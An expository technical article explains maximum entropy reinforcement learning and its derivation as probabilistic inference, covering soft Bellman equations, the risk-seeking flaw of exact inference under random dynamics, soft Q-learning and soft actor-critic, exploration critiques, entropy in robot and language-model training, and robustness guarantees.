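# Maximum entropy reinforcement learning and control as inference

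## The entropy-augmented objective and its derivation as inference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the standard version, there is always a best policy that picks one action in each situation. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping choices random, so the agent spreads its behaviour over all the good ways of doing a task. Control as inference derives nearly the same goal from probability theory. It assumes that the agent behaved optimally and uses Bayes' rule to work out which actions are probable given that assumption.

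Maximum entropy reinforcement learning and unconstrained inference give the same policy when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are stochastic, unconstrained inference favors overly risky actions, and the inference must be constrained to use the true dynamics for the two to agree.

### States, policies and entropy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which for a walking robot might be the position and speed of every joint. It chooses an action a, receives a numerical reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities p(s′|s, a) of the possible next states are called the dynamics. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

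Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a state:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms.

With two actions, the entropy ranges from 0, for an agent that always takes the same action, to log 2 ≈ 0.69, for one that chooses each with equal probability. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative.

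The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The KL divergence of a policy from the uniform policy equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the policy's entropy, so a bonus for entropy is also a penalty for diverging from the uniform policy.

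The preference for entropy comes from statistics. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few constraints on a distribution should adopt the one with the most entropy that satisfies them, because it is the least committed. The link to inference comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating hidden states also solves certain control problems. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) described problems in which the agent incurs a KL penalty for altering the transition probabilities. An exponential change of variable then makes the equation for the optimal values linear. Hilbert Kappen reached related results in continuous time, and Marc Toussaint adapted approximate inference algorithms to planning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) used Jaynes's principle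 to infer what drivers value from the routes they take. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) put these ideas into one notation and became a key reference for the field.

### The objective and its solution

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the maximum entropy objective as the policy that maximises

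E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

The temperature α is the weight on entropy. As it approaches zero, the ordinary reward objective returns.

The solution rests on soft values. The soft value V(s) is the best achievable sum of future reward and weighted entropy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that begins with action a. Each depends on the other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

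V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. An ordinary Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, and takes the maximum over actions. The soft equations replace this maximum with a "soft maximum", the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For tasks with no fixed end, a discount factor γ below one multiplies V(s′), which is equivalent to the task stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step.

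The exponential policy exp((Q − V)/α) maximizes average Q plus α times entropy in every state. For any policy, this sum equals V(s) minus α times the policy's KL divergence from the exponential policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so only the exponential policy attains the maximum, V(s).

Suppose an agent with α = 1 chooses once between an action with reward 2 and an action with reward 1, and the episode then ends. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39 and 2.72, so the agent takes the better action with probability 0.73. The soft value is log 10.11 = 2.31, the sum of 1.73 in average reward and 0.58 in entropy. An agent that always took the better action would score 2.00 on this objective, and one that chose at random with equal probability would score 2.19.

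At α = 0.1, the difference between the actions counts ten times as much. The agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, and the soft value exceeds 2 by less than 0.00001. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving α. Rescaling the rewards therefore changes how random the agent is, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it doesn't change which policy is best.

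The agent receives the entropy bonus at every state it visits, so the bonuses available later can affect where it goes. Suppose it must enter one of two rooms, each with four buttons. In room A, one button gives a reward of 1 and the other three give −10 each. In room B, all four give 0. An agent that maximizes only reward enters A. At α = 1, room B has a soft value of log 4 ≈ 1.39 against 1.00 for room A, so the agent enters B about 60% of the time, giving up reward for the freedom to choose any button. Haarnoja and colleagues stress this difference from older methods, which add randomness to the current choice without steering the agent towards states that leave it many good options.

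### From optimality to soft values

Levine obtains the same equations without mentioning entropy at the start. The derivation sets α = 1 and attaches to each time step a fictitious yes-or-no variable Oₜ, the optimality variable, with

p(Oₜ = 1|sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A probability cannot exceed one, so rewards must not be positive. This is a mild restriction, because if rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from all of them leaves the policy unchanged. In the choice between 2 and 1, subtracting 2 leaves rewards of 0 and −1. The step then counts as optimal with probability 1 under the better action and 0.37 under the worse. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the better one a probability of 1/1.37 = 0.73 given that the step was optimal, which matches the earlier result.

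The exponential looks arbitrary for one step and makes more sense over many, because probabilities multiply while rewards add. Conditional on every step being optimal, a trajectory τ has probability

p(τ|O = 1) ∝ [ p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) ] exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The bracketed term is the probability of the state sequence under the dynamics, given the actions. The exponential reweights it by total reward. With deterministic dynamics, the bracketed term is the same for every feasible trajectory from a given start, so a trajectory with one unit less total reward than another is about 2.7 times less probable.

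An agent needs a policy, however, and a distribution over complete histories is not yet one. To extract it, Levine uses the standard algorithm for chains of this kind, which passes "messages" backwards from the final step. The message β(s, a) is the probability that every step from now to the end is optimal, for an agent that starts in s with action a. The message β(s) is the same probability averaged over uniformly random actions. At the last step β(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)), and each earlier message follows from the one after it:

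β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) Σ p(s′|s, a) β(s′), summing over next states.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given optimality is proportional to β(s, a)/β(s).

Now take logarithms, with Q = log β(s, a) and V = log β(s). The average over actions turns into V = log Σₐ exp(Q), the ratio of messages turns into π = exp(Q − V), and with deterministic dynamics the recursion turns into Q = r + V(s′). These are the soft Bellman equations at α = 1. Other temperatures need only exp(r/α) in the definition of the optimality variable. (The uniform average also contributes a constant at each step, the logarithm of the number of actions. Levine drops it, which is harmless as long as every state offers the same number.)

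A second route to the result shows where the entropy comes from. A policy π generates its own distribution over trajectories, the product of the dynamics and the action probabilities. Levine takes the KL divergence of that distribution from the posterior, meaning the distribution conditional on optimality. The dynamics appear in both and cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is

−KL = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

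and the average of −log π is the policy entropy. So the policy whose trajectories lie closest to the posterior is the one that maximises reward plus entropy.

The figure of 0.73 in the example reflects the chosen temperature, though the terms "posterior" and "optimality" may suggest that it measures the agent's doubt about which action is better. The agent knows for certain that 2 is more than 1. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that this posterior has in general no close relation to the probability that an agent should assign, given its evidence, to an action being the best. An agent that has tried an action once gets the same policy as an agent that has tried it a thousand times if their estimates of its reward agree.

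### When outcomes are random

The backward messages work equally well with random dynamics, but their logarithms no longer give the soft Bellman equation. The recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)],

in the form with temperature that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives. The ordinary average E[V(s′)] has gone, and in its place stands a soft maximum over outcomes that the agent does not choose. One very good outcome can dominate the result even if a disaster is just as likely.

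Suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a state of value 0 or a state of value −10, while a safe action always leads to a state of value −2. At α = 1 the gamble gets the value log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = −0.69, which is higher than the safe action's −2 even though the gamble's average value is −5.

| At α = 1 | Exact inference | True dynamics imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Q of the gamble | −0.69 | −5 |
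| Q of the safe action | −2 | −2 |
| Probability of gambling | 79% | 5% |
| Average value the agent really gets | −4.36 | −2.14 |

Exact inference correctly computes what is likely to have happened given success, which is a different question from how to act. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of events as well as those of actions. Given that all went well, the chance that the gamble ended at −10 falls from one half to about 1 in 22,000. Similarly, many of the people who became millionaires overnight held lottery tickets, but that doesn't make buying a ticket a good decision. Levine describes the resulting policy as that of an agent that has some control over the dynamics and incurs a penalty for changing them. The agent has this kind of control by design in Todorov's linearly-solvable problems, but not in most systems. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic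 Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, point out that in general no policy produces the transitions such a solution requires.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. As α approaches zero, the soft maximum over outcomes approaches the value of the best outcome with nonzero probability. At α = 0.1, exact inference picks the safe action about four times in a billion. Unlike the maximum entropy objective, exact inference therefore does not recover the ordinary reward objective at zero temperature.

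*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of objectives with two separate parameters. The entropy weight α is the temperature, and λ sets the degree of risk-seeking, with values near zero meaning indifference to risk. Plain inference corresponds to λ = 1/α, so lowering the temperature to get closer to pure reward-seeking raises λ by the same factor.

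Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, show what the exact posterior policy optimises. They study control problems in which a parameter η sets the attitude to risk. For small η, the objective is the expected cost plus η/2 times the variance of the cost, so a negative η favours policies whose results vary widely. The posterior policy is the limit of the optimal policies as η falls to −1, so it is risk-seeking in a precise sense.

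### Imposing the true dynamics

Letting inference choose only the policy fixes this. Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution by searching a simpler family for the member closest to it in KL divergence. Levine uses the family of trajectory distributions with the true starting state and dynamics, so only the action probabilities π(a|s) can vary. The dynamics then cancel from the KL divergence whether or not they are random, the remaining objective is again reward plus entropy, and the recursion is Q = r + E[V(s′)] with an ordinary average. The gamble's value returns to −5, and the agent takes it about 5% of the time because of the entropy bonus. That percentage shrinks as the temperature falls.

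Normally one restricts the variational family because the exact answer is too hard to compute, and a richer family gives a better approximation. In the gamble, however, the exact answer is easy to compute but wrong. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a looser approximation that leaves the dynamics free. The inferred dynamics then shift probability towards high-value next states, and the optimism returns. The restriction therefore adds a fact that is missing from the probability model, which is that the agent controls its actions but not its luck. Levine concedes that fixing the dynamics by hand is "a bit unsatisfying" as probabilistic modelling, then shows that it fits the variational scheme.

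There are less ad hoc ways to derive the restriction to the true dynamics. In the two-setting family of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, indifference to risk is enough. The penalty for assuming false dynamics is a KL divergence divided by λ, so in the risk-neutral limit, as λ goes to zero, the penalty grows without bound and only the true dynamics remain.

Eight years before Levine's tutorial, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived the soft Bellman equations with an ordinary average in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by considering what an agent can know when it acts. Their "causal entropy" measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states revealed so far. They criticise Ziebart's own 2008 method as unsuitable for random environments because it conditions actions on future states, which cannot influence earlier actions. They also prove that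 the causal version minimises the worst-case error in predicting an agent's actions among all models that match certain observed averages, a guarantee the older method lacks.

The equivalence between maximum entropy control and inference is therefore stronger when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known. In that case it is exact and needs no restriction. Conditioning on success cannot change the next state, because only one is possible, so the best policy reproduces the posterior with a KL divergence of zero. Ito and Kashima add that the maximum entropy policy then solves their risk-sensitive problems for every η above −1, so the attitude to risk makes no difference in that range, even though the policy is random.

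With random dynamics, the equivalence generally holds only under the restriction, and the best policy remains some distance from the posterior. In the gamble, the smallest KL divergence from the posterior that any policy can reach under the true dynamics is 1.50. The policy taken directly from the posterior, which gambles 79% of the time, has a divergence of 3.39 under the same dynamics, so it matches the posterior poorly even though it was derived from it.

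How much this matters depends on how much the possible next states differ in value, as well as on how random the transitions are. When the values differ little, exact inference overvalues an action by roughly their variance divided by 2α, so randomness between equally good outcomes does no harm. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues offer some evidence from a related problem, planning for reward without an entropy bonus. They compared several kinds of inference on 5,000 small synthetic problems with varying amounts of randomness. Their own method, which accounts for what the agent can and cannot choose, beat all the others at high randomness even though it was only approximate, but an exact search for the single most probable trajectory did better at low randomness. Established methods were also competitive on four of the six domains taken from a 2011 planning competition, which were nearly deterministic,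 so a researcher who tests only on such tasks could easily miss the problem.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for planning by inference. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, the best-known algorithms for the maximum entropy objective, avoid it because they take an ordinary average over next states.

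## Soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic and the claim of better exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error must explore by trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic explore by following the random policy that the maximum entropy objective favours. This randomness keeps the agent from settling too early on one of several options that look equally good. But it does not direct the agent towards options the agent knows little about, so this way of exploring can fail badly when the best option looks poor at first.

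### Soft Q-learning

When there are few states and actions, a computer can solve the soft Bellman equations by applying them repeatedly to a table of values until the values settle. Continuous joint angles and motor torques do not fit in a table, so Haarnoja and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the soft value Q(s, a). The agent stores every transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer. Each training step draws a random batch from this buffer and moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). An older copy of the network supplies V(s′), which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

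Acting on these values is harder because, with continuous actions, the optimal policy, which is proportional to exp(Q/α), can have several separate peaks and cannot be sampled directly. Soft Q-learning therefore trains a second network, the sampling network, to turn a state and random noise into an action. The training rule moves sampled actions towards higher values of Q and away from each other, so that they spread over the peaks. If it did not move them apart, they would collapse onto a single best action, and the method would closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a popular algorithm of the time that learns one action per state and explores by adding noise to it.

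Boltzmann exploration, a simpler way to randomise behaviour, also picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), but its Q is the ordinary value, which ignores entropy. In the earlier two-room example, the ordinary values of A and B are 1 and 0, so at α = 1 a Boltzmann agent enters room A 73% of the time, whereas a soft Q-learning agent prefers room B.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft Q-learning with DDPG in simulation. In the simplest task, a point on a plane starts midway between four equally good goals. The soft Q-learning policy produced paths to all four, while the DDPG policy produced paths to only one, picked at random. In the second task, a snake-like swimmer earns reward for speed in either direction and a larger reward for passing a finish line on one side. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming towards the finish line, but 20% of DDPG runs ended up swimming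 the other way. The third task put a four-legged robot in a maze with two passages that look identical at first, but one is blocked further on. All soft Q-learning runs found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

The options in these tasks look equally good until the agent discovers a difference, which is the situation where an entropy bonus should help most. It is also unclear why soft Q-learning did better than DDPG. DDPG's policy picks only one action per state, so soft Q-learning may have done better because it planned for future entropy or simply because its policy could keep trying two directions.

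### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning converges to the right policy only if the sampling network approximates exp(Q/α) well. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) removed this dependence by restricting the policy to a simple family, usually Gaussian distributions whose mean and spread come from a neural network. This network is the actor, and the network that estimates Q is the critic. The algorithm, SAC for short, alternates between two steps.

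The evaluation step estimates the soft values of the current policy, as opposed to those of the best possible policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)], averaging over the policy's own actions.

The improvement step moves the policy towards exp(Q/α). That target is rarely a Gaussian, so the algorithm projects it onto the family by choosing the member with the smallest KL divergence from it:

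π_new = argmin KL(π′ ‖ exp(Q/α)/Z), where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

This projection is the same as maximising average Q plus α times entropy within the family. For a finite set of actions, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the projection never lowers the policy's soft value and that repeating the two steps leads to the best policy in the family. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which makes small gradient updates to both networks and never completes either step. SAC's Gaussian policy has a single peak, so it largely loses the ability to represent several distinct choices, which was the main attraction of soft Q-learning.

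Two other components of SAC have little to do with entropy. SAC trains two Q-networks independently and uses the lower of their estimates, because a policy trained to maximise a single network's estimates tends to choose actions whose values that network has overestimated. It also learns from a replay buffer. The target r + γV(s′) requires only one recorded transition and depends on the current policy only through V(s′), so SAC can reuse data collected by older policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used alternative, discards its data after each round of updates.

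The 2018 experiments compared SAC with DDPG, PPO, soft Q-learning and TD3, an improved version of DDPG that introduced the two Q-networks. Each algorithm ran five times per task with different random seeds. SAC matched the others on easy tasks and beat them by a wide margin on hard ones, such as a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. DDPG made no progress on the humanoid. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with lower final performance. These results made SAC a standard method, though the scores are now of historical interest.

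SAC was sensitive to the scale of the rewards because only the ratio of reward to temperature matters. On a four-legged running task, small rewards produced a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit them. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and stopped improving. The right scale differed from task to task. Rewards also grow as an agent improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

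A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), lets the user set a target for average entropy instead of setting the temperature α. The algorithm raises α when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. Because the target applies to the average over states, the policy can be precise where one action is clearly better and random elsewhere. Automatic tuning worked well on every benchmark task, and a small four-legged robot using it learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

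### Which use of entropy helps

The first 2018 paper tested whether entropy was responsible for SAC's results by comparing SAC with a deterministic variant on the humanoid task. Results were similar across five runs of SAC but varied widely across five runs of the variant. However, the variant both removed the entropy bonus and replaced the learned random policy with a deterministic one plus fixed noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewarding entropy from the effect of learned randomness.

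*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) reports a more informative test. In SAC, entropy keeps the current policy spread out during the improvement step, and adds a bonus to Q during the evaluation step for reaching states where the policy will be random later. The paper's variant, SACLite, keeps entropy in the improvement step but removes the bonus from the evaluation step.

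SACLite did as well as SAC or better on most tasks, with nine seeds each. The two performed almost identically on four locomotion tasks from the original SAC experiments. SACLite did much better on two of four robot-arm tasks and on three of eight tasks from another standard suite. Yu and colleagues conclude that entropy in the policy update accounts for most, if not all, of the benefit to exploration. They also found that the entropy bonus in Q can distract the agent from the task, for instance by rewarding it for prolonging an episode.

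This weakens the original case for the maximum entropy objective, because planning for future entropy distinguishes it from randomising each choice separately. However, few of the tasks resemble the maze with two similar passages, so the objective may still help in tasks like that. In some settings, even the policy update may not need entropy. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports variants of SAC for Atari games that still performed well without either use of entropy, provided that the policy took ten optimisation steps per update instead of one.

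### What the agent does not know

O'Donoghue and colleagues' objection that the "posterior" over optimal actions doesn't account for the agent's own uncertainty matters most for exploration. Their simplest example has N actions and single-step episodes. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a fixed reward of either 2 or −2, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1 (0.999 in their experiment).

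They measure performance by regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than one that knows the rewards from the start. The Bayes-optimal agent, which minimises average regret given its initial beliefs, tries action 2 immediately if enough episodes remain. If the reward is 2, its regret is 0. If the reward is −2, its regret is 3 and it never takes the action again. Its average regret is therefore 1.5.

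Thompson sampling takes much less computation and also does well. Before each episode, the agent samples a possible world from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that world. Here it tries action 2 with probability one half in each episode until it learns the payoff. If action 2 is good, the agent misses it once on average and loses 1. If action 2 is bad, the agent eventually tries it and loses 3. The average regret is 2.

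Soft Q-learning uses only the average estimate for action 2, which is 0, lower than the estimate for every other action. The more alternatives there are, the less often the agent tries action 2. The table shows what the exponential policy does with 100 actions.

| Policy with N = 100 | Average number of episodes before first trying action 2 | How often it takes action 2 after learning that it pays 2 |
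|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 99 | 1% |
| α = 1 | 269 | 2.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 2.2 million | 99.6% |

With a high temperature, the agent finds the good action sooner but then rarely uses it. With a low temperature, it almost never finds the good action, though it would use it if it did. Even for the uniformly random policy, the average regret up to the first trial of the good action is about 51, and it grows in proportion to N. The regret of the Bayes-optimal agent and of Thompson sampling does not depend on N.

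K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced earlier, fixes this with a small change. It replaces the average estimate of an action's value with α log E[exp(Q/α)], where E is the average over the agent's beliefs about the value Q. At α = 0.1 this gives action 2 a value of 1.93 instead of 0, and the agent tries it 99% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues give 2.2 as an upper bound on K-learning's regret on this problem.

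The same formula produced reckless policies under exact inference when outcomes were random. Optimism was a mistake there because the odds stay the same however often the agent gambles. When the agent is instead optimistic about an unknown reward, a single trial corrects any error by revealing whether action 2 gives 2 or −2. In larger problems, K-learning approximates the formula by adding to the reward a bonus that shrinks each time the agent takes that action in that state, and it changes the temperature on a set schedule. The bound on its average regret then matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

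The second test, DeepSea, requires a long sequence of correct choices. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2^N episodes, or once in a million for N = 20. The entropy bonus doesn't help because every state offers the same two moves. Thompson sampling and K-learning solved large grids, both with tables of values and with neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not.

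O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that algorithms derived from the inference view are easy to combine with neural networks and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. They leave open whether K-learning would keep its advantage in large, complex problems.

### Later results in robot control

Many robot tasks reward every bit of progress, so they are closer to the favourable case. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) describes SAC as one of the most widely adopted algorithms in deep reinforcement learning. SAC still compares well with deterministic methods on older benchmarks. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), SAC scored higher than TD3 on eight of ten simulated tasks, averaged over ten seeds. TD3 scored more than twice as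 high as SAC on a swimming task and about the same on a humanoid task.

Results for more complex humanoid robots are less clear. *FastTD3* (2025) adapted TD3 to train on many simulations in parallel, and an equivalent version of SAC learned more slowly. Seven months later, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that a retuned SAC was slightly ahead on several walking tasks. They suggested better exploration as the reason but did not test this. Their changes included a limit on the policy's randomness and a very low starting temperature, because too much exploration had sometimes destabilised training. The ranking evidently depends on such details and on the objective.

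With many joints, a policy can also be very random without exploring anything useful. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent divide a fixed budget of noise among the 61 action dimensions of a simulated humanoid. In a basketball task, the agent put much of the noise into its left thumb, which had no role in the task, and kept its legs and torso nearly free of noise when the ball hit. Its final score was 1.8 times that of FastTD3. Removing the ability to redistribute noise lowered final scores across twelve tasks, so part of the gain came from keeping randomness away from the joints that mattered.

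Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, found that the timing of the noise mattered more than its amount. Changing the target standard deviation of the actions from 0.05 to 0.25 made little difference to final scores. Holding the same random disturbance for several steps sped up learning and raised scores, because independent disturbances at each step tend to cancel out before the body moves far. FlashSAC beat PPO and strong methods that reuse past data across more than 60 tasks, and a real humanoid could climb stairs after about 4 hours of training in simulation, compared with nearly 20 for PPO. But most of the design concerns larger networks, fewer updates and a more stable critic, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of entropy. Kleuker and colleagues also improved SAC on continuous control by changing only how the critic learns from stored data.

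### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the final answer. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a common problem in this kind of training, in which the policy's entropy falls rapidly and the model stops producing varied attempts. Early remedies reused the entropy bonus, usually as a term in the policy update.

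The weight of the entropy bonus has proved hard to set. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) reports that a small weight barely affects entropy and a large one can make it explode. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), a bonus could make the model choose tokens uniformly at random, which produces gibberish.

A robot that makes a random movement usually ends up in another workable position, whereas most tokens in a language model's vocabulary would ruin a line of reasoning. This risk accumulates with length, which is a large part of the difficulty. If the bonus adds a 0.1% chance of a ruinous token at each step, about 90% of 100-token answers would avoid one, compared with fewer than 2% of 4,096-token answers. *TRE* (2026) found a matching pattern on mathematics problems, where a mild bonus helped when answers were short, but every weight tested reduced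 performance once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

Some evidence favours less entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which training a model to lower the entropy of its own outputs, without labelled answers, substantially improved its results in mathematics, physics and coding. But *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) cites analyses showing that performance can improve without a drop in entropy. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), notes strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, and suggests applying the bonuses to selected tokens because uncertainty is concentrated where a model plans its next move.

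*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that total entropy is a poor measure of exploration, which would make these findings easier to reconcile. A model can lose entropy by making fewer errors, by settling on one wording for the same argument, or by dropping a correct way of solving the problem. Only the last removes a useful alternative, but a uniform entropy bonus rewards variety in errors, wording and solutions equally.

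## Robustness to changed rewards and changed dynamics

Entropy may also help after training, when the agent meets conditions it did not train for. A robot may have to carry a heavier load, an obstacle may block its usual path, or the reward may have been slightly wrong. The maximum entropy objective has an exact guarantee against some changes in the reward and a looser one against some changes in the dynamics. In simulations, agents trained at high temperatures coped with moderate physical disturbances that made ordinary agents fail. Maximum entropy training does not protect an agent whose reward is far from what its designer intended.

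Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over r̃ and p̃ in the robust set of E[ Σₜ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] ].

The robust set is the collection of altered rewards r̃ and altered dynamics p̃ over which the guarantee holds. The worst case can be pictured as the choice of an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the member of the set that is worst for that policy. Many methods designed for robust RL train such an adversary alongside the agent, which adds components and settings to tune. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, showed that the maximum entropy objective already includes an adversary.

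### Changed rewards

Consider a single choice at α = 1. The robust set in Eysenbach and Levine's reward theorem contains every reward r̃ for which

log Σₐ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the adversary's budget. Cutting an action's reward uses up budget at an exponentially rising rate, and raising a reward frees some. The adversary gains most from cuts to the actions that the agent takes often, so the best attack on a policy π makes exp(r − r̃) proportional to π. The worst reward is then

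r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − ε,

and the policy's average under it is its average original reward, plus its entropy, minus ε. Apart from the constant ε, this is the maximum entropy objective, so the policy that maximises the objective also has the best worst case.

In the earlier choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.73. With ε = 0, the worst-case reward is 2.31 for both actions. This equals the soft value but is higher than either true reward, which is surprising for a worst case. It happens because a budget of zero requires every exponential in the sum to be less than one, so every reward in the set is higher than the original. The set excludes the original reward because leaving both rewards unchanged makes the sum 2, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 exceeds the budget.

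With a budget of log 2, the adversary does the most harm by setting the reward to 1.62 for both actions. This lowers the reward for the better action by 0.38 and raises it for the worse one by 0.62. The agent's average reward drops to 1.62, from 1.73 under the true rewards. Under the same budget, an agent that always took the better action could get as little as 1.31, and one that chose uniformly at random could get as little as 1.50.

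A fixed budget does not change which policy is best, so it is easy to leave out. But it determines which changes the guarantee covers and how much reward it promises. Eysenbach and Levine state only that a suitable positive budget exists and do not subtract it from the objective. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restored both the budget and the temperature to the formula. (They count the budget from the cost of leaving the reward unchanged, so their zero corresponds to log 2 here.)

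According to an appendix to the 2021 paper, raising the temperature shrinks the robust set for rewards, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The missing budget explains this too. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. With a uniform reference, the best policy stays the same, but the robust set includes the original reward and grows with temperature. In the two-action example, neither reward can fall by more than 0.07 at α = 0.1, and the guaranteed average is 1.93. At α = 10, the limit is 6.9 and the guaranteed average is 1.51.

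These limits are stricter than they look. With a uniform reference and no extra budget, the adversary can cut one action's reward only by raising the other's by at least as much. At α = 1, for example, a cut of 0.5 to the better action requires a rise of at least 1.05 in the other. Lowering one action's reward without raising the other's requires extra budget, and the guarantee falls by the amount of budget added.

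Brekelmans and colleagues allow any reference policy and a wider family of divergences. For the KL penalty, the adversary changes each action's reward by −α log(π/π₀), which lowers the reward for actions that the policy favours more than the reference does and raises it for the others. When the policy is optimal, these changes make every available action equally good, as is standard in game-theoretic equilibria. In their grid-world example, which is a longer task, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal from the square next to it and raises the reward for moving towards the water, where the agent is penalised.

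In tasks with several steps, the budget limits an average over the states the agent visits, so the adversary can concentrate its budget on a few important states. The robust set also changes with the policy, so the theorem does not compare all policies against one fixed set of possible rewards.

### Changed dynamics

The guarantee for changed dynamics requires positive rewards and a different training reward. For an episode of T steps, Eysenbach and Levine define the pessimistic reward

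r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a),

where H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm penalises very low rewards more than it credits high ones. The entropy term favours places where the outcome is already random, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. Their theorem states that a policy's worst-case return on the original reward is at least T exp(J), where J is the policy's maximum entropy objective computed with r̄ under the original dynamics.

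The proof turns a change of dynamics into a change of reward. The average return under the altered dynamics equals an average under the original ones, with each trajectory's return weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The logarithm of this weight is a sum over time steps, which behaves like an extra reward chosen by the adversary, so an argument like the one for changed rewards applies. The proof twice uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the result is a lower bound and usually not an equality.

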